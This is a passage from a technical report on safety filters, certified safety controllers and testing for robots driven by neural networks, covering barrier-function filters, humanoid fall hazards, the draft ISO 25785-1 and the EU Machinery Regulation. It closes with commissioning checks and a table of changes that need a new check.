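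RAIL's 0.8% collision rate is surprising, because it is meant to rule out collisions and Jung and colleagues found none in their own tests. One of its assumptions may have failed here. For example, RAIL assumes that the arm's acceleration will stay within the maximum seen in the demonstrations plus a small margin, and a network might exceed that.

X-Safe's advantage depends heavily on its fallback. The arm used the fallback in only 4% of time steps, but replacing it with a stop cut the success rate from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck close to obstacles.

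The team then tested X-Safe on a real UFactory xArm7, with 25 runs in each setting. The network had learned to pick up and place an object with no obstacles present, and the team put a cylinder in the arm's usual path.

| Setting | Success | Runs with a collision | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 64% | not applicable | 48.9 s |
| Obstacle, no filter | 52% | 100% | 53.7 s |
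| Obstacle, X-Safe | 44% | 0% | 96.6 s |

The filter clearly prevented collisions, although with only 25 runs, all collision-free, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence). The drop in success rate from 52% to 44% is less certain, because it is a difference of only two runs (13 versus 11). The increase in time is clearer. In the failed runs with X-Safe, the network kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle and the fallback kept pushing it back, so the arm made no progress.

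X-Safe's guarantee covers only nearly static obstacles, and Beaudin and colleagues leave moving people to future work. Even for a fixed obstacle, it guarantees only that, with 99.5% confidence, at most 2% of the region contains collisions. That does not directly limit how often the arm will hit something, unless its commands are spread evenly over the region.

### Why filtering costs success

Jung and colleagues found that their best-performing networks sometimes owed their results to frequent rule violations, and succeeded much less often once the filter prevented these. For example, a network that reaches the can by pushing other objects aside has to find another route. But some weaker networks completed more tasks safely with the filter, because it forced them into a better way of doing the job.

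A filter also takes the arm into situations that were missing from the network's training, such as suddenly slowing down beside a box. Beaudin and colleagues suggest training the network with the filter switched on. This could recover some of the lost success without weakening the guarantee, because the filter still checks every command.

### Barrier-function filters

A barrier-function filter usually corrects commands by projection. It can use the function from the previous section, B = d − v²/(2a). At each step, the filter looks for the acceleration u that minimises

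(u − u_network)², subject to: rate of change of B ≥ −α·B

The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the network's own. In the earlier example with α = 5 per second, the arm had to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more when it was 0.2 m from the zone. If the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² at that point, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead. If the network is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. To protect a whole arm, engineers add a condition for each part and each obstacle, and the filter solves them together.

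The method is fast and doesn't require a complete braking plan in every cycle. However, according to Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a single barrier function often doesn't remain valid when the robot makes or breaks contact with something, because the equations of motion change abruptly. An arm that presses brackets into a tight fixture might need separate functions for free motion and for contact.

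### Does a safe command always exist?

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many barrier-function filters lack a proof that some command satisfies their condition. The filters work only if such a command exists, which researchers often assume. Their safety guarantee is then circular, because it assumes that some controller can keep the robot safe.

Kim distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones. A candidate is non-negative only where the robot is not currently in collision. It becomes valid once someone proves that, everywhere in the claimed safe region, the real motors can carry out a command that satisfies the condition.

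A common candidate for B is the distance to the zone, d. If the example arm is 0.1 m away and approaching at 1.5 m/s, B is positive even though the arm can no longer stop in time. Kim gives the extreme example of a robot that touches a wall while moving into it at the speed of light, which is still safe by this measure. The safe states are those with v²/(2a) ≤ d, the braking invariant from the previous section.

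Kim also argues that many successful demonstrations prove little because their models leave out inertia. If an arm's speed could change at once, a command to stand still would always keep it clear of fixed obstacles, so even a crude filter would work. Kim ran 100 simulated trials in each of several settings to show the difference:

| Simulated robot | Filter | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
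| No inertia (a disc or a three-joint arm) | Simple check of the next position | 0% |
| No inertia (a disc or a three-joint arm) | Barrier function | 0% |
| Disc with inertia | Simple check two steps ahead | 87–93% |
| Disc with inertia | Barrier function, α = 1 or 2 | 0% |
| Disc with inertia | Barrier function, α = 5 | 50–82% |

The last two rows show how much α matters. Suppose a filter based only on distance lets the arm approach at up to α·d. As the arm gets closer, this limit falls at a rate of α·v, so the arm may have to decelerate at that rate. At 1.5 m/s, α = 5 would require braking at 7.5 m/s², but the example arm's guaranteed braking is only 5 m/s². With α = 3, it would need 4.5 m/s², which is within that limit.

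Many industrial arms follow speed commands closely, which supports using the simpler models. Ignoring inertia is reasonable at 0.1 m/s, because the example arm brakes within 1 mm, but at 1.5 m/s it leaves out 225 mm of braking distance.

Kim would keep barrier functions but prove that they are valid. Engineers should check the condition against the real motor limits. If some states have no permitted command, engineers can lower the robot's top speed or use a smaller α, although the robot will be slower near obstacles. For systems with few variables, they can also use reachability analysis to compute the largest region in which the robot can stay safe. A failsafe planner avoids the problem by finding and verifying an actual stop before it approves any motion.

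People make the problem harder because they can close the distance even while the arm stands still. The example arm can retreat at no more than 1.5 m/s, so a worker walking at 1.6 m/s can catch up with it. A filter that requires a positive distance at all times would eventually have no safe command left. For people, the filter therefore has to count a stationary arm as safe, as speed and separation monitoring does.

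Kim simulated a related problem with a mobile robot among 20 moving obstacles. Over 500 runs, a barrier-function filter reduced the collision rate from 19.4% to 10.8%. Kim attributes the remaining collisions partly to conflicting conditions, where moving away from one obstacle means moving towards another.

### Tests with moving hazards in 2026

Researchers have begun to put such filters on vision-language-action models, but the moving hazards in their tests are mostly objects, not people. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) tested a barrier-function filter on π0.5, a widely used model. At the start of each run, a vision-language model identifies the object to avoid and a detector locates it. The filter then tracks the object as it moves. It encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five egg-shaped volumes and the object in another, and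 keeps the arm's volumes away from the object's.

| Average over six simulated conditions | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Task completed without a collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |

A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter takes at most 2.2 ms in 99% of cases, while each call to π0.5 takes at least 177 ms.

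The test is much easier than protecting a worker. The simulated hazards moved at 50 mm/s, and a person walks 32 times faster. The filter updates the hazard's position every 0.25 s, during which a worker can walk 0.4 m. It also leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. Most importantly, if the filter finds no command that meets its conditions, it executes the network's original command, which is the case that concerns Kim. The arm would need a verified stop instead when it is near people.

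*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that uses the vision-language-action model's own attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of an image influence its output. The researchers chose an obstacle slower than the arm so that a competent filter should succeed. A person walking up to the example cell would not be slower than the arm.

*CarryOn* (2026) compares filtering with safer training. Its developers tested a version of π0.5 that had learned from 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, and it still violated safety conditions in 52.6% of episodes. They also tried their filter on two other vision-language-action models:

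| Model | Filter | Episodes with a violation | Task completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLSA, an earlier filter | 42.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | CarryOn | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| VLAct | VLSA, an earlier filter | 44.8% | 13.0% |
| VLAct | CarryOn | 26.1% | 13.9% |

The new filter prevented many violations, but the robots still completed fewer than 15% of tasks safely, since a filter can block a bad movement without giving the robot a good one to make instead.

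*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) includes a moving person, but only in simulation, and the robot is a vehicle rather than an arm. The vehicle has to drive to a goal within 50 seconds using a safety filter that relies on ordinary camera images. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of controller, filter and scene.

A filter that protects people also needs to know where they are. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested whether three vision-language models could recognise from video that a robot was touching something or about to. The best result was 56% on a score that penalises both missed collisions and false alarms, while a human expert reached 74% on the same clips. A filter that relied on one of these models would often get a wrong answer.

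## Certified safety functions and robots that cannot simply stop

A safety filter and the computer it runs on can both fail, so most plants add a separate safety controller. This certified computer monitors the arm's speed and position and stops the arm if either crosses a limit. Solvers can now prove properties of small neural networks, so a verified network might seem able to replace this controller.

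### Could a verified network replace the safety controller?

Three facts count against using a neural network as a safety function, but they don't rule out every network. A safety function needs a known hardware failure rate, retraining a network voids any earlier proof about it, and a proof about a network doesn't cover the robot's sensors or brakes.

Engineers calculate a performance level largely from the failure rates of components. A network's weights don't wear out, so the relevant failure rate is that of the computer running them. A small network could run on the same duplicated, self-testing hardware as any other safety program, with the same hardware failure rate. It would also need the same protection against memory errors. In the toy network from earlier, v = 2·ReLU(d) − 2·ReLU(d − 0.5), one flipped bit can turn the minus sign into a plus. At 1 m from the restricted zone, the network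 would then command 3 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and the example arm needs 1.2 m to stop from that speed. A second processor running the same calculation and comparing results would catch the error. Hardware is a bigger obstacle for large networks, because they need powerful processors that are much harder to assess than a simple safety controller.

Retraining voids the proof, just as changing a conventional safety program invalidates its earlier tests. A plant can freeze the network and repeat the proof after every change. The proof took Corsi and colleagues less than an hour for each of their safety modules, though an assessor would still have to review the new version. A plant has little reason to retrain a speed monitor, because the formula for stopping distance stays the same even if new brackets require a new way of gripping. This is a good argument for keeping the monitor separate from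 the network that packs the brackets.

The third premise also applies to conventional controllers. If worn brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², a formula that assumes 5 m/s² is as wrong as a network that does. With either controller, the plant needs reliable sensors and regular brake tests. The objection is much stronger if the network calculates distances from camera images, because the network is then part of the sensor, and engineers can't define in terms of pixels what the proof should establish.

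In principle, a small verified network could be a safety function if it converted certified distance measurements into a speed limit. There is little reason to use one, because the braking formula does the same job with a few multiplications and a square root, and an assessor can check it by hand. A network is more useful for detecting people, but nobody can yet prove that it will detect every person.

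The evidence for a person detector must therefore come from measured performance. *Built for the Real World*, a statement from the American humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics, proposes two principles for standards on AI in safety functions. Developers should measure how well a model performs and identify why it fails, and they should keep monitoring it after deployment in case its performance drifts. Both principles are sensible, but showing that a detector meets performance level d by testing alone could take millions of visits by a worker, as in the earlier calculation for an unfenced robot.

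### A network that proposes and a certified layer that limits

The usual arrangement lets the network propose motion and gives a separate certified layer the power to stop it. In the example cell, it could work like this:

1. The learned controller commands a movement.
2. Ordinary software caps the speed at 0.9 m/s and filters commands near the tray's zone or a person.
3. The safety controller reads its own joint sensors and a laser scanner. It stops the arm if the speed exceeds 1.1 m/s, if a monitored part enters the zone or if somebody comes too close.

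Only the third step needs a performance level, if its limits are enough to protect people. The network must have no way to change the safety controller's settings or delay its stop signal. The plant can then replace the network without altering the certified layer.

A better network still makes the cell safer. Suppose the safety controller fails dangerously once per million hours, and a daily test finds such failures. If the network issues a command that would exceed a limit every few minutes, nearly every failure leads to a violation before the next test. If it issues such a command only once a year, a failure lasts 12 hours on average before the test finds it, and the chance of a violation in that time is about 1 in 730. The violation rate falls from about one per million hours to one per 730 million hours. This assumes that the network and the safety controller fail independently, which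 may not hold if they share a sensor or power supply.

In *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes a more elaborate protective layer that it developed for Hitachi. The institute's engineers started with a list of general AI risks, assessed how each could affect the robot, and chose measures to reduce those risks while the robot runs. The measures are of three types, self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking, and together form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the network. The design follows ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety.

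The institute tested the envelope on a simulated arm that had learned by trial and error to carry a cube to a target. Over 10,000 scenarios in which a worker entered the workspace in different ways, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the network would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no figures for safety or success, so a plant can't judge whether it would agree. Even 10,000 scenarios without a violation would only show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The simulation also didn't test the reliability of the hardware that would run the envelope.

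### When cutting the power is dangerous

A fixed arm can respond to any emergency by switching off its motors and applying its brakes. A standing two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if the power goes off. Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility (formerly Agility Robotics) unveiled on 15 September 2026, is about 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

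If a robot of that size toppled like a rigid, uniform pole, the top would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.81) = 7.3 m/s, and the fall would release about 1,100 J. SARA shield, the filter that limits contact energy, allows a blunt robot part to hit a hand with at most 0.49 J. A real humanoid would probably fold at its joints, so these figures are rough, but they are high enough that a fall could seriously injure someone.

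A standing humanoid could fall on somebody 1.8 m away without taking a step. Speed and separation monitoring does not account for this hazard, because it classes a stationary robot as safe at any distance.

Agility encountered this problem with earlier versions of Digit. By the third generation, the robot's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. Safety engineers usually want a lost signal to trigger a stop. On Universal Robots' arms, for example, a broken cable can activate a safety plane. Applying the same principle to Digit created a new hazard, because the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller.

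Agility then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that after someone presses the emergency stop, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d.

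A controlled stop works only if the robot can still balance. If the balancing software caused the emergency, the safety controller may have no safe stop available. The certified layer can limit where and how fast a humanoid walks, but it can't protect people independently of whatever keeps the robot upright. The main fallbacks have different weaknesses:

| Fallback | What must keep working | Remaining danger |
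|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Nothing | The robot falls at once |
| Stand still with the power on | Balance, for as long as anyone is near | A later fault makes it fall |
| Sit down, then cut the power | Balance, until it is seated | Someone arrives before it is down |
| Walk out of the way | Balance, navigation and detection of people | It approaches someone else |

A robot in a stable seated position doesn't need to balance, but sitting down takes time. Suppose a robot reacts in 0.1 s, sits down in 2 s and has to finish before anyone comes within 1.8 m. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.4 m in that time, so the robot has to detect them at least 5.2 m away, before any allowance for measurement errors. The example arm needs only 1.22 m at full speed.

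### Digit 5

Agility intends Digit 5 to work near people without barriers, which it calls cooperative safety. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), the robot watches for people with sensors and AI algorithms and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position." It may move aside for someone walking towards it or stand still while someone passes. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

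Corners are particularly difficult because the robot's sensors can't detect a person before they come into view. If someone walks out 3 m away and heads straight for the robot, they come within 1.8 m of it in 0.75 s. The robot has to sit down in less time than that, stay further from corners or use other sensors as well.

Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Digit 5 gives visual and audible signals when it is about to move. The signals help people keep clear, but the safety case can't depend on everyone noticing them. The article also says that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

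The onboard safety controller can intervene without a cloud connection, while Agility's fleet software, Arc, coordinates the work. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT Robotics is adding a handheld device for stopping a robot and systems that give it information its own sensors can't. An external camera, for example, might detect a person behind a corner or a stack of pallets. If the camera's signal fails, the robot should slow to a speed that suits its own sensors rather than cut power, because an abrupt loss of power could make it fall.

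Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation, but its deployed robots have worked inside safeguarded cells. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the record would show at 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate is below about one per 22,000 hours. Performance level d requires a rate below one per million hours.

A failure rate that seems negligible for one robot may not be negligible for a large fleet. If 500 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would accumulate 3.65 million hours a year, and a safety function that only just met level d could fail dangerously three or four times in that period. Not every failure would injure someone, since a person would also have to be nearby when the robot needed the function.

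### Halos and what outside bodies have assessed

Agility is using NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer and Halos Core software in the system that Digit 5 will use to detect people. Halos Core is part of Halos OS, the operating-software stack in Halos for Robotics, a set of safety products built around IGX Thor that NVIDIA (2026) announced in June. The set also includes a device that connects sensors and a design for using external cameras to influence a robot's behaviour.

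NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory that helps robot makers prepare for certification. The US accreditation board ANAB has accredited it, and certification bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions recognise it as part of their process. But NVIDIA has a commercial interest in robots that use its products, so a separate certifier's decision is important.

It is easy to confuse these assessments with a certificate for the robot. They cover different things:

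| Subject | Assessor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier Digit at one e-commerce site | Laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety agency | Passed for that site |
| Digit 5 | Third-party certifier | Planned |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor connection | TÜV Rheinland | Inspection for certification readiness under way in June 2026 |
| Thor chip and Halos Core | TÜV SÜD | Inspection for ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles |
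| NVIDIA's inspection laboratory | ANAB | Accredited |

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports the first assessment and concludes that Digit is now a "regulatory-approved asset". This overstates the result, which the company also describes as site-specific. The laboratory evaluated the robot's mechanical, electrical and interaction hazards at one installation. It did not establish that a later model could work without barriers elsewhere.

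In November 2026, MoveTheNeedle.news still described cooperative safety as a development goal. Agility expects to give the first customers access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and aims to make it generally available at the end of that year. Until a certifier publishes the scope of its assessment, a plant should treat the robot's ability to work safely near people as a company claim.

### A standard for robots that balance

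A certifier also needs requirements to assess the robot against. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a planned Part 2 will cover its integration into an application. The draft excludes places open to the public and robots whose travel a person controls continuously.

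Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. The standard would then appear around mid-2028, after Agility's target date for general availability of Digit 5. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to adopt it as a European standard. Until it appears, manufacturers can use existing standards for parts of the robot, such as ISO 13849 for its safety controller, but have to justify their own approach to falls.

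### The EU Machinery Regulation

Legal requirements in the European Union will change before the standard is finished. The new machinery regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027 (Pilz, 2023).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a safety component as a physical or digital component, including software, that fulfils a safety function and is sold separately. The definition covers only components whose failure would endanger people, and only if the machine can work without them or with ordinary components in their place. The network that packs brackets isn't a safety component, because it doesn't fulfil a safety function and the robot can't do its job without it. A separately sold neural network that stops the robot when it detects a person could be one.

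The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that a third party must assess, so manufacturers can't just declare conformity themselves. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machinery with such a system built in.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stops learning before installation. The word suggests behaviour that keeps changing, which would exclude a frozen network. But Cristal Standards (2025) argues that most machine-learning components probably qualify, because they evolved during training and remain hard to predict afterwards. That is one organisation's interpretation, not a legal ruling. A manufacturer with a learned person detector should settle this with an assessment body early,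 especially if it plans to sell in Europe in 2027, as Agility does.

In the usual arrangement, a conventional certified controller performs every safety function, so the learned controller falls outside the self-evolving category on either interpretation. The manufacturer still has to assess the risks of the whole machine.

The EU's consolidated text of 29 May 2026, a reference version with no legal effect, includes one amendment, from October 2024. The amendment adds provisions for emergencies in the EU's internal market and leaves the definitions of safety component and safety function unchanged. The European Commission can change the list of categories as technology develops. Reasons for requiring third-party assessment include a lack of suitable harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. If standards for learned safety components mature, the Commission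 could therefore move these components to the less strict part of the list.

### Rules in the United States

US law puts more of the burden on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots. Its General Duty Clause instead requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards. A laboratory's field evaluation can help an employer show compliance but doesn't remove that duty.

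ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the US adoption of ISO 10218, so an unfenced bracket-packing cell would face much the same technical requirements in both markets. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it, although OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard.

### Commissioning the cell

Before production starts, the plant has to confirm that the finished cell behaves as its calculations assume. This is called commissioning. Technicians should drive the arm with a test program, because the learned controller may never produce the worst-case movement when they need it. For the example cell, with its speed monitor set to 1.1 m/s, the main checks would be:

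| Check | Method | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed monitor | Raise the speed gradually with nobody in reach | The arm begins to stop within 0.1 s of passing 1.1 m/s |
| Stopping | Trigger a stop at 1.1 m/s in the worst posture with the heaviest load | At most 0.23 m and 0.32 s |
| Tray zone | Approach every side with the tool, elbow and load | No part enters the protected space |
| Laser scanner | Move a test object in from every possible approach | Detection at least 1.2 m from the arm |
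| Lost signals | Disconnect the scanner and other safety inputs in turn | The arm stops each time |

The scanner's distance allows for a fault that accelerates the arm at 4 m/s² during the reaction time. The arm then reaches 1.5 m/s and travels 0.36 m before it stops, while the worker walks 0.64 m. Adding the 0.2 m allowance for reach and position errors gives 1.2 m. Many real sensors would need a larger allowance. If the plant permits contact, technicians also need to measure forces.

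For a walking robot, testers would have to repeat the stops on the site's ramps and most slippery floors, with and without a load. They should also disconnect the robot from any external safety equipment and check that it stays upright or sits down safely.

### Which changes need a new check

The plant should record the version of the network, the safety settings, the tool and the layout at commissioning. It can then work out which results still apply after a change:

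| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Retrained network, same safety limits | Task performance, grip, release of parts and how often the filter intervenes |
| Retrained network in a safety function | Its proof, its detection tests and the assessor's approval |
| New gripper or workpiece | Tool dimensions, stopping distance, zones and contact forces |
| Moved tray, bin, wall or scanner | Zone boundaries, hidden areas and separation distance |
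| Higher speed limit | Stopping distance, separation distance and contact forces |
| New brakes, motors or safety software | Stopping distance and every safety function that relies on them |

Measurements of the robot's stopping performance remain valid after retraining if they cover the worst permitted motion. However, the retrained network may grip a bracket by the wrong end or release it somewhere else, and a speed monitor would not detect either error. If the filter suddenly intervenes ten times as often, the plant should find out why, even if the robot has never exceeded a limit.

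A new gripper can affect people's safety even if the network stays the same. Suppose a heavier gripper reduces the example arm's guaranteed braking from 5 to 4 m/s². With the same speed monitor, the required scanner distance rises from 1.20 to 1.37 m. If the technicians leave the scanner field unchanged, a worker could be 0.17 m too close before the arm reacts.

In the EU, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on a manufacturer's legal duties. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Retraining the packing network within unchanged limits would probably not qualify. Raising the speed limit could qualify if the manufacturer hadn't planned for it and the plant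 had to connect another scanner and modify the safety controller to keep workers safe.
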